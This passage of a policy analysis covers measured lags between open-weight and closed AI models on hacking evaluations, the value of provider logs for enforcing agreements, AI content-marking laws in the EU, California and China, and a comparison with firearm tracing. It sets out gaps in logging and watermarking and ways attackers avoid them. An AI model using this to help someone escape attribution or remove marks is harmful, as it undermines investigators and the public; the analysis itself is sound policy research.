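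AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from this. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag in hacking therefore seems to have shrunk while Epoch's general figure rose slightly, so there is no clear overall trend.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The result was very different for Kimi K3, which was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but scored far below the top US models on ExploitBench. This test, included in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and checks whether it can build a complete attack from it. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of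 32.2% for K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models succeeded in an average of 20.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did much better. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

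Epoch's figure of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's estimate in large part because Epoch counted up to October, when it published the result. If Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, as it had planned, the model was about four to six months behind the same two GPT models at release.

AISI repeated the exercise with harder networks in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had "broadly held", although the closed models of spring 2026 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the lag as about four and a half months. That figure uses K3.1 Pro's launch date in October. The lag was closer to five months when the weights became available to download. On a small company network with standard protections, K3.1 Pro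 completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.

| Measurement | Lag | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months | Average since January 2023 |
| General index, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test | Average since January 2026 |
| General tests of GLM-5.2, July 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months | Release of the open model |
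| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months on public ones, 8–10 on private ones | Release of the open model |
| General index, November 2026 (Raschka) | 2 months | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
| Hacking tests, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months | Release of the open model |
| Hacking tests of GLM-5.2, July 2026 (CAISI) | 4 months | Release of the open model |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | 6–7 months | Day of the comparison |
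| Simulated networks, December 2026 (Faisal) | 4½ months | Launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Six months is a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, though it could be off by a couple of months either way. It would be a poor guess for an ability that nobody has tested, such as designing a pathogen.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

All these measurements count the lag from when a closed model is available for testing, but its developer may have had it for some time before that. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. If a company finishes a model three months before release, a measured lag of six months corresponds to an actual lag of nine months.

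During those extra months before release, only the developer's staff, partners with early access, perhaps a government, and anyone who has stolen the weights can use the model. An attack beyond the ability of every public model would therefore point investigators to a very small group. But outsiders cannot test a model they don't have, so they may not know that such an attack is possible, let alone which company's model could do it. If someone stole the weights, the developer would also have no log of how the thief later used them.

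Developers of open-weight models also delay releasing weights, though so far only briefly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights. During such a delay, only the developer hosts the model, so a log may exist. Each extra month of delay would also add a month to the lag.

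Moonshot also tried to make the released model less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. If this worked, the lag could be longer for writing exploits than for attacking networks. AISI's December tests can't show whether it is, because according to Faisal they did not cover exploit development. They do show that a model with some hacking skills removed can still match the June frontier at breaking into networks.

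Distillation probably shortens the lag, since it spares open developers some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. They can distill a closed model only once they have access to it, so a company that keeps a model private also delays its imitators. None of these measurements separates the effects of distillation and the open developers' own research, so nobody can tell from them how much the lag would grow if closed providers stopped distillation.

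Open models that run on an ordinary computer lag further behind than the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. For roughly the first six months after a new ability appears, an attacker who wants to use it needs a closed provider, which can keep a log. For up to another six months, the attacker may need a model as large as Kimi K3, which requires rented or expensive hardware. After that, a gaming computer may be enough, and there is no rental to trace. The finding concerns general benchmarks, so small models may take longer to catch up at hacking.

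### What six months is worth to an agreement

Suppose states sign a five-year agreement not to use AI to break into hospital networks, just as closed models become able to do it. Six months later an open model can do it too, and attackers can run that model privately for the remaining 54 months. Provider logs can cover all use of the prohibited ability for only

6 / 60 = 10%

of the agreement. A two-month lag would give 3% and a ten-month lag 17%, so on this reading it hardly matters which benchmark is right. If open models can already do the prohibited thing on the day of signing, as they can with phishing letters, the figure is zero. If closed models gain the ability only two years into the agreement, nobody can break that rule with AI before then, and the logs cover six of the remaining 36 months, or 17%.

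The lag is worth much more if the agreement covers whatever the most capable models have recently become able to do. With a steady six-month lag, closed models always have a band of abilities, gained in the past six months, that open models do not yet have. The band lasts for the whole five years, but its contents change. On Epoch's hacking index, it ran from 160 to 171 in October 2026. Mythos Preview's score of 165 was well above every open model in April and still in the band in October, but a slightly better open model would put that score below the band.

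AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, and reviewers had found no known way to break into it. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed in all 12 of their attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every completed run. In December 2026, a fully automated attack on a network like this would have been a good reason to ask OpenAI and a few other companies to search their logs. AISI expects open models to reach the current closed frontier during 2027, after which the same attack would be much weaker evidence of its source.

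These two readings support different policies. For a fixed prohibited use, the lag is mainly a warning period. Hospitals can use the six months to fix their networks, perhaps with help from the closed models. After that, states need another way to detect violations. An agreement that relied on provider logs to enforce a permanent ban would have a serious gap in detection for most of the time it was in force.

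The moving band is a reason to place a standing duty on the few companies at the frontier to keep logs of dangerous use and search them on request. The duty would stay useful only if someone regularly tested open and closed models and updated the list of abilities it covered. A list drawn up in April 2026 would have been partly out of date by November. States might also try to widen the band by limiting the release of weights, which would be a much more demanding commitment than keeping logs.

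### Attackers who don't need the frontier

Both readings overstate the value of logs if attackers can do what they want with an older model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals have little need for newly discovered flaws, because years-old ones still work well for them. Sanabria had seen AI improve phishing messages and clone websites, but little evidence that attackers commonly used it to find new flaws. Open-weight models have been capable enough for this kind of crime for some time.

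Attacks that look advanced may not need the newest model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks when the fixes were public but users had not yet received them. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index at the time. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model did not have to discover the flaws, because a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is.

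Price is another reason to use an open model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated the following costs:

| Model | 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra runs help if a model sometimes succeeds. With K3.1 Pro's success rate of three in ten, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Extra runs don't help with a step that a model can never manage, and on the simulated network DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. Defenders of a real network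 might also notice the failed attempts, whereas nobody was watching AISI's networks. The prices are for the developers' own services, which may keep logs. An attacker who wanted to avoid logging would have to pay for hardware instead.

Some attackers will go on using closed models anyway, as the known cases suggest, so logs can stay useful for longer than the lag.

### When an attack seems too difficult for an open model

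It is also hard to prove that an attack was beyond every open model. At the usual 95% confidence level, twelve failures on Zero Energy rule out only success rates above about 22%. A model that succeeded 20% of the time would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, and an attacker with time and money could make many more than 12 attempts. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. An attacker might do so by training the model on hacking or giving it better tools.

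Skilled people could also have done the difficult part themselves and left the rest to an open model. Investigators can usually see what happened on the victim's network, but not who or what decided each step. The difficulty of an attack is therefore a reason to ask closed providers for their records, but if the providers found nothing, it would be weak evidence in a dispute between states.

Even when the attacker used a closed model, the log is useful only if the provider looks for the activity and shares what it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that providers find half of the prohibited use on their services and share half of what they find. Investigators would then get evidence on a quarter of the cases in the six-month window. If one provider at the frontier refuses to cooperate, attackers who know this can use its model while the ability is still new.

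Victims may not discover an intrusion until long after it happened, by which time an open model could carry out the same attack. The investigator then has to judge the attack by what open models could do on the day it took place, and ask the provider for logs from that day, if it still has them.

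## Laws that require AI content to be marked, applied to open weights

The output of most open-weight models will probably stay unmarked unless the law requires a mark. The European Union, California and China all have laws on marking AI content. These laws are mainly meant to help the public recognize artificial content, and they mostly bind companies that run AI services. A developer who only publishes weights has few duties under any of them.

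### The case for marking as public information

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of proposed changes to the state's law, gives several examples of the deception these laws respond to. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake.

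A mark can help the public even if it is easy to remove. Most people who make a picture with a popular app have no reason to remove the mark, so a social media site that reads it can easily inform millions of viewers. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that Josh Becker, the state senator who co-wrote the law, compared the mark to a "nutrition list" of what went into the content. From 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users this information.

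Becker told the Assembly committee that visible labels can lead people to assume that anything without a label is authentic. Unmarked pictures from open models would then be more convincing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the opposite danger, known as the liar's dividend, in which people who know about deepfakes dismiss real recordings as fake. In response, California requires cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to add a hidden mark to real recordings by default.

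A law that gets most AI pictures marked does a reasonable job of informing the public. It is less useful to investigators, because the content they need to trace often comes from people who don't want it marked.

### Who counts as the provider of an open model

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

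The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain who counts as a provider. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation, but national authorities will probably follow them. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether or not users pay. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from the transparency obligations in Article 50.

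Weights alone are a different matter. The Commission counts a model as a component, and Article 50 does not apply to someone who supplies only a component under an open-source licence. The duties therefore depend on what each company does with the same model:

- Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service. For users in the EU, it is a provider and has to mark the output.
- Moonshot also publishes the weights. Article 50 does not require it to build a mark into them, though the Commission encourages developers to do so.
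- A German company builds a chatbot on those weights and offers it under its own name. The German company is the provider. It can use a mark that Moonshot built in, but it remains responsible if the mark is inadequate.
- Another company trains the German chatbot further and releases it under a new name. That company becomes the provider of the new system.

A criminal who downloads the weights and adds the software to run them might technically be a provider, because the Commission's examples of providers include an organisation that builds a system for its own use. A phishing gang is unlikely to watermark its letters, so the rule could matter only as an extra penalty after the police had found the gang by other means.

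The maker of a program like LM Studio supplies almost everything except the model, so it is less clear whether the maker counts as a provider. If regulators decided that it did, the program might have to watermark text by default. Careless users would leave the watermark on, but anyone else could switch to llama.cpp or change the code.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to reduce that risk. The Commission suggests that this may include marking at model level where appropriate. A regulator could use this to press the developer of a very large open model to add a watermark, but it does not require every such model to have one.

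### How the code of practice softened

A code of practice explains in more detail how to comply with Article 50. Providers can show that they comply by signing the code or in some other way. Independent experts wrote three versions of the code, and the request to developers of open weights became weaker over the three versions.

The first draft, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. An investigator would want this kind of mark. The second draft, which the law firm Covington dates to 5 March 2026, only encouraged marking at the model level.

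The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, final text of 10 June 2026) keeps model watermarking voluntary, since it defines "encouraged" as not legally required. It uses "model watermarking" for a watermark that a system adds while it generates the output. A developer could therefore follow the advice by publishing such a watermark alongside the weights, and a user who runs the model at home could leave it out.

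The experts had little legal basis for demanding more than a voluntary request, since Article 50 binds the providers of systems, not of models. They also had a technical reason for caution, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens the watermarks that researchers have built into model weights. But a developer that doesn't want its model traced can ignore a voluntary request.

The code normally requires signatories to prohibit users from deliberately deleting marks in a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, but for open-source models and systems it requires only a note in the documentation. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee what happens downstream.

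The code also does not require companies that host models to keep logs. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the first draft required internal logging "where necessary", while the final version made it optional. Any logging under the code must be limited to outputs, and Bontcheva and colleagues say it is not a general commitment to keep prompts. This protects users' privacy, but a company could comply with the marking rules and still have no record linking a phishing letter to a customer.

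### What a European mark covers and reveals

Under the code, pictures, audio and video normally need two marks: a digitally signed note in the metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words of English. The phishing letter in the earlier example is exactly 200 tokens, so it wouldn't need one, though that is long enough for a convincing message about an unpaid invoice.

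Longer letters can also go unmarked. The Commission lists AI translations among the minor alterations that need no mark, but a rewrite that changes a text's style and meaning does need one. A scammer who drafts a letter in one language and has a hosted model translate it could therefore get an unmarked letter from a provider that complies with the law. How often this happens depends on whether providers exempt translations or mark all output.

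The exclusion of source code matters more for cyberattacks. Article 50(2) does not cover programs, scripts or configuration files, and the Commission extends this exclusion to comments that are integral to the code, so the tutorial-style notes in the script that Google's analysts examined would probably need no mark. Messages between AI agents are also exempt if no person is meant to see them, as are an agent's web requests. These exclusions make sense for a law against deceiving people, since running a script on a computer doesn't mislead anyone about who wrote it. But they also mean that an attack by AI agents might contain almost nothing that the law requires anyone to mark.

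The Commission says the duty focuses on the artificial origin of content, "not on who created the content". Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to record the system's name, the company's name and the time of creation in the metadata, but make the model and its version optional. The minimum legal mark therefore shows only that AI made or altered the content.

In practice, a text watermark will often reveal the provider anyway. Each signatory has to offer a detector for content from its own system, so a positive result points to that system. Several details of the code would help an investigator to use these detectors:

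- Police get free access without a limit on the number of requests, even where the company restricts its text detector to verified experts.
- By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their detectors work together. One option is a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use, so that the police would not have to try them all.
- A user can download a signed result with the time and a hash of the tested content, which makes it easier to prove later what the detector found.
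- A company that shuts its detector down without replacing it has to hand it over to the authorities.

The mark supports attribution better than the law's stated aim would suggest, but it identifies the provider of the system, who may not have developed the model. If a German company's chatbot runs on Moonshot's weights, the mark may lead to the German company and reveal nothing about Moonshot. That is useful to a prosecutor, because the company might have a log, but it could mislead a state that wants to know whose model someone used in an attack.

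The code offers little for AI content that carries no mark. In June, Bontcheva and colleagues considered detectors that work without a mark too immature to meet the Act's standards, and made them optional. Robust methods for marking text also remain limited, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm. It expects the strictness of the rules to depend at first on how each national authority enforces them.

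### California's rules for licences and download sites

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, 2024) took effect on the same day as Article 50(2). The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the experts behind the European marking rules, who called the two regimes aligned. The regimes differ in two ways that matter for tracing.

California requires hidden marks only in images, video and audio, so the rule doesn't cover text such as the phishing letter or the malware. Where a mark is required, it must contain much more information than in Europe. As far as is technically feasible, it must include the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier for the content. An investigator with a marked deepfake would learn from the mark alone which system made it. If the provider kept a record of which account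 received each identifier, the police could try to obtain that record.

The Act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a further bill, SB 1000, removed this threshold on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative system publicly accessible in California.

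SB 942 also requires providers to make licensees keep the marking function (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2024, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

Revoking a licence could work between two companies with a contract. It works badly for weights that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who its licensees are, revocation does not delete the file, and a criminal would ignore it. Some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are expressly irrevocable, so a developer that wanted the power to revoke would have to choose different terms.

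SB 1000 rewrote these duties. The June version of the bill shortened the deadline to 72 hours, but applied it only to "identifiable" licensees and stated that providers did not have to monitor how licensees used or modified a system. If the enacted law kept these terms, a developer who releases weights to anonymous downloaders has almost nothing to enforce.

California's most direct rule on open weights applies to the sites that distribute them. A 2025 law bars sites that offer source code or model weights for download from knowingly providing a generative system that lacks the required marks (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and would cover Hugging Face.

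Legislators weakened this rule before passing it, as shown by the successive versions listed in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). An earlier version applied even if the site didn't know that marks were missing. It required marks that were permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and it banned tools designed mainly to remove them. The final version added the word "knowingly" and dropped the ban on removal tools.

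A site that hosts as many edited models as Hugging Face can plausibly claim not to know which ones leave out the mark, at least until someone complains. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI providers, large platforms and camera makers, but AB 853 does not include download sites in that list. The penalty might therefore do little to deter a large company that runs one.

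It is also uncertain what the rule requires of a file of weights. An image generator's weights produce the picture, but separate software usually writes the metadata. A developer might comply by supplying software that adds the mark, though a user could then edit it out. If the courts instead required the mark to appear whatever software the user chose, the developer would have to build a watermark into the weights. Researchers have removed one such watermark, Stable Signature, by training the model further.

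The rule could still be useful for images. If the large sites stopped offering image generators that don't mark their output, many people who make deepfakes at home would produce marked ones without thinking about it. The rule should change very little for text and code, because California does not require them to be marked. A site can keep offering GLM-5.3, or a version of it without safety training.

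### China's labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. The Measures cover text, images, audio and video. Companies must add a visible or audible label to content that might confuse the public, and a hidden label to the metadata of the files they produce.

The hidden label must indicate that AI made the content and include the service provider's name or code and a reference number. It identifies the company that ran the service, but not necessarily the model. The rules encourage companies to watermark the content itself but do not require it. The label is stored in the file's metadata, so it is lost when someone copies the text of a phishing letter from a labelled document into an email.

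A provision on logs may be more useful to investigators than the labels. Users can ask a provider for content without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. These logs record some of the people who asked for unlabelled content, and neither the European code nor California's Act requires such a record. A foreign investigator would still need a Chinese company or the Chinese government to share the logs.

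The measures have no separate rule for open-weight models. They apply to companies that provide online services, and they build on China's 2023 rules for generative AI. Those rules cover services offered to the public in China and exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. DeepSeek therefore has to label the output of its own chat service, as does any other company that offers DeepSeek's model to the Chinese public. Publishing the weights does not in itself create a duty to mark what other people generate with them. Many of the strongest open models come from China, but its fairly strict labelling rules do little to make those models traceable in other countries.

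### Private users, foreign states and armed forces

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a machine-readable mark | Images, audio, video and text, but not code; the code of practice exempts text of up to 200 tokens | Images, audio and video | Files of images, audio, video and text |
| What the mark must identify | Only that AI made or altered the content | Provider, system, version, time and a unique identifier | Service provider and a reference number |
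| Developer who only publishes weights | Encouraged to add a mark | Possible licence duties; limits on download sites from 2027 | No separate duty |
| Person who runs the weights privately | Little or no duty in practice | No marking duty unless they offer a system to the public | Must declare AI content they post online and must not maliciously remove labels |
| Armed forces' own systems | Excluded | Outside the rule unless accessible to the public | Outside the rule unless they serve the public |

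The AI Act has separate duties for people who use AI systems, but they do not apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of such use include making deepfakes and posting them on social media. Someone who regularly makes money from an activity cannot rely on this exemption, so a professional scammer would not qualify. Even so, the scammer would not have to label a phishing letter, because the users' duty to label content covers only deepfakes and text published to inform the public about matters of public interest.

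China's ban on maliciously removing labels applies to everyone, including private individuals. But someone who runs a model that doesn't add labels at home has no label to remove. The duty to declare AI content begins only when they post it publicly online, so it doesn't cover phishing emails.

The law can reach foreign companies more easily than private users. Article 50(2) applies to a provider anywhere in the world if it offers its system in the EU, and can also apply if people use the system's output there. The Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough on its own to make the article apply. A Chinese company with European customers therefore has to mark its chatbot's text, but it would probably not be responsible for a letter that a hacker in a third country wrote with a service the company never offered in Europe.

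The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers both European and foreign armed forces. A foreign intelligence service that builds a phishing system from downloaded weights would have no duty to mark its letters, and even if it had one, no European regulator could realistically fine it. The Act also makes an exception for systems that the law authorises the police to use against crime.

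California's Act does not cover military systems closed to the public, and China's measures concern services for the public. States that wanted each other's military or intelligence output marked would need a separate agreement. Under current law, an intelligence officer who writes a long letter with an ordinary European chatbot should still get marked text, because the provider's duty doesn't depend on who the customer is. The same officer can avoid the mark by running an open model on a government computer.

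## What firearm serial numbers show about marking, removal and tracing

The United States has required serial numbers on commercially made guns since 1968, while laws on marking AI content are new. People can file the number off or, with some skill, build a gun that never had one. Traces still succeed for most of the guns that American police submit, which makes firearms a useful precedent for marks that users can remove or avoid.

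### How a US gun trace works

The Gun Control Act of 1968 gives the gun trade two duties. Manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Licensed businesses must also record every gun they acquire and pass on. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) runs the country's only tracing centre. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes what happens after police recover a gun:

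1. The police send ATF the serial number, manufacturer, model and calibre, usually online.
2. ATF checks the description. Police initially misidentify about 30% of guns, but ATF can resolve most of the errors.
3. ATF searches the records it already holds, such as thefts from dealers and sales of two or more handguns to one buyer within five business days.
4. If nothing matches, ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler received the gun, the wholesaler which dealer received it, and the dealer who bought it. Each has 24 hours to answer.
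5. The dealer finds the form that the buyer filled in, and ATF gives the buyer's name to the police.

The trace normally ends with the first retail buyer because federal law requires only licensed businesses to keep records. If the buyer sells the gun privately to a stranger, federal law does not generally require either of them to record the sale. The trail resumes only if the gun returns to a licensed dealer, whose books can show a later buyer. Theft also breaks the trail, and the trace may lead to the victim. According to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, owners and dealers reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, over 95% from private citizens.

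ATF has to ask each business in turn because Congress has forbidden it to spend money on centralising dealers' records. It receives the records of dealers who go out of business, and *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that ATF used these to complete 46% of the trace requests made in 2022 and 2023. If an active dealer ignores trace requests, ATF can demand its records for the past three years and then its new records every month. ATF has not had to do this since 2002.

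### How often a trace succeeds

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. The success rate depends on what counts as success:

| Result | Share | Guns covered |
|---|---|---|
| ATF confirmed at least the manufacturer or importer | 84% | All requests in 2021 |
| ATF identified a buyer | 80% | Guns recovered in the US in 2023 |
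| The buyer was the person found with the gun | 13% | Guns traced to a buyer, 2022–2023 |
| ATF traced a gun whose number someone had obliterated | 28% | Requests for such guns, 2000–2021 |

Of every 100 guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing in 2022 and 2023, ATF traced about 80 to a buyer, but only about ten were known to still be in that buyer's possession. Police did not identify who had nearly a third of those 80, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Even so, a trace usually gives detectives someone to question rather than the person who committed the crime.

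Sometimes the buyer is the culprit. After a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, ATF traced a gun left at the scene to Robert Crimo III, whom investigators had not yet identified. They arrested him within hours.

Combined traces can also help show how guns reach criminals. Guns sold in 2022 made up an estimated 6.7% of all sales over the previous 20 years, but 22% of the crime guns that police recovered in 2023 and ATF traced to a buyer. Thieves would not normally know a gun's age before taking it, so ATF takes the high share of new guns as a sign that many reach criminals soon after leaving a dealer, for example through straw purchases, in which someone illegally buys a gun on another person's behalf. ATF cautions that traced guns are not a random sample of crime guns.

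### Why a filed-off number can reappear

A steel stamp presses a serial number into the metal hard enough to distort the crystals below the visible grooves. Filing the surface smooth removes the grooves but may leave some of the distorted metal. An examiner can polish the surface and apply an acid solution, which etches the distorted metal at a different rate from the surrounding metal and makes the digits visible again. If the gun is steel, the examiner can also magnetise it and apply fine magnetic particles, which may gather along the old digits.

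These methods fail if someone grinds or drills through the whole distorted layer. They also work less well on some newer marks made by laser, because a laser removes metal without pressing on the metal beneath. US rules require a serial number to be at least 0.003 inches (about 0.08 millimetres) deep, which makes casual removal harder but does not stop someone with a power tool.

A partial serial number can be enough to trace a gun. If an examiner reads six digits of an eight-digit number, 100 possibilities remain, and the manufacturer's records may show that only a few of them belong to guns of that model and calibre.

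Between 2000 and 2021, ATF received 204,387 trace requests for guns with obliterated serial numbers and traced 56,603 of them, or 28%. A trace can fail even after an examiner restores the number, if a dealer's record is missing, so 28% is not the rate at which laboratories recover numbers. The share traced fell from 34% in 2000 to 23% in 2021. ATF's figures do not show whether criminals removed numbers more thoroughly, the marks became harder to restore or something else changed.

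Perhaps more surprisingly, few criminals seem to remove the serial number. Guns with obliterated numbers made up only 1.7% of trace requests in 2021. Their real share of crime guns may be higher, since police might not submit a gun that looks untraceable. But ATF identifies a buyer for 80% of the guns it is asked to trace, which would hardly be possible if removal were routine.

### The law on removed and missing numbers

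Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a gun with a removed or altered serial number if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. A federal judge in West Virginia ruled in 2022 that this ban violated the Second Amendment. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 2024, reasoning that law-abiding people do not commonly use such guns for lawful purposes.

Some guns never had a serial number. According to TechSpot (2026), people may make guns for their own use, as long as metal detectors can detect them, and generally don't have to number them. Many of these "ghost guns" come from kits or 3D printers. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treats some kits and unfinished frames as firearms, so sellers need a licence and must add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Licensed dealers must also number any home-made gun they take into stock.

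Opponents argued that the Gun Control Act did not allow ATF to regulate such products. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the act covers "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers", as quoted in ABA Journal. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the challengers contested the rule as a whole, based on the scope of the act. The court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

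The Trump administration kept the rule, and a gun-rights group was still complaining about this in April 2026 (Reason, 2026). On 17 August, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, declared key parts of it unconstitutional. He found a violation of the right to bear arms and also considered the rule too vague (Reuters, 2026). The injunction protects only the company Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members (Josh C, *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*). The rule still applies to everyone else, but the injunction could cover many more people as they join the foundation.

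Police are finding many more home-made guns than they used to. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* counts 1,629 suspected cases in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, equivalent to about 5% of the crime guns submitted for tracing that year. The total includes devices that turn an ordinary gun into a machine gun, and part of the increase reflects better reporting by police. Most of these weapons have no number that could lead to a buyer, so tracing them records only that police found them.

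*ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a proposed rule that would let dealers discard sales records after 20 or 30 years instead of keeping them indefinitely. Half of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 had been sold less than three years before police recovered them, so the change would mainly affect investigations of old guns.

### The international agreement on tracing

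The UN General Assembly adopted the International Tracing Instrument in December 2005. It covers small arms and light weapons, from pistols to portable missile launchers. States promise to do the following:

- Require manufacturers to give each weapon a unique mark that identifies the manufacturer, the country and the individual weapon.
- Mark imported weapons as far as possible, and make sure that their own armed forces' weapons have marks.
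- Keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20.
- Answer tracing requests from other states, and give reasons if they refuse.

The instrument is a political commitment and is not legally binding. A state may also withhold an answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security. The UN Firearms Protocol of 2001 is legally binding on the states that have joined it, but the United States has not joined, and the protocol exempts transfers between governments.

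It is hard to judge how well states keep these promises. The instrument has no inspectors, so reviews depend mainly on reports that states write about themselves every two years, and many states skip a round. A report that a country has a marking law does not show that it answers foreign requests. In a 2014 report, the UN Secretary-General warned that the polymer frames of many modern guns are difficult to mark durably. In 2024, states agreed to set up an expert group on new weapon designs and manufacturing methods.

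Cooperation on individual cases can work without a binding treaty. The *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that police agencies in 52 countries use ATF's online system to trace guns that came from the United States. This helps them because ATF can use domestic marks and dealers' records. A country whose dealers kept no records could help much less, even if it promised to answer requests.

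### How far AI models resemble guns

None of these figures concern AI, so any lesson for open-weight models is an inference from how the two systems work. A watermark in a model's weights resembles a serial number in that the developer or manufacturer adds it before the product leaves its control. But unlike a serial number, which belongs to one gun, the watermark is normally the same in every copy of a released model, so it is closer to the make and model stamped on a gun. Glock 9mm pistols made up nearly 12% of the crime guns traced in 2022 and 2023, so a detective who knew only the make and calibre would still have a great many possible owners.

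A developer could instead give each downloader a copy with a different hidden mark. This would require people to identify themselves before downloading, and would work only until one of them reposted their copy. Thousands of computers might then hold files with the same "serial number", which would identify only the person who reposted the file.

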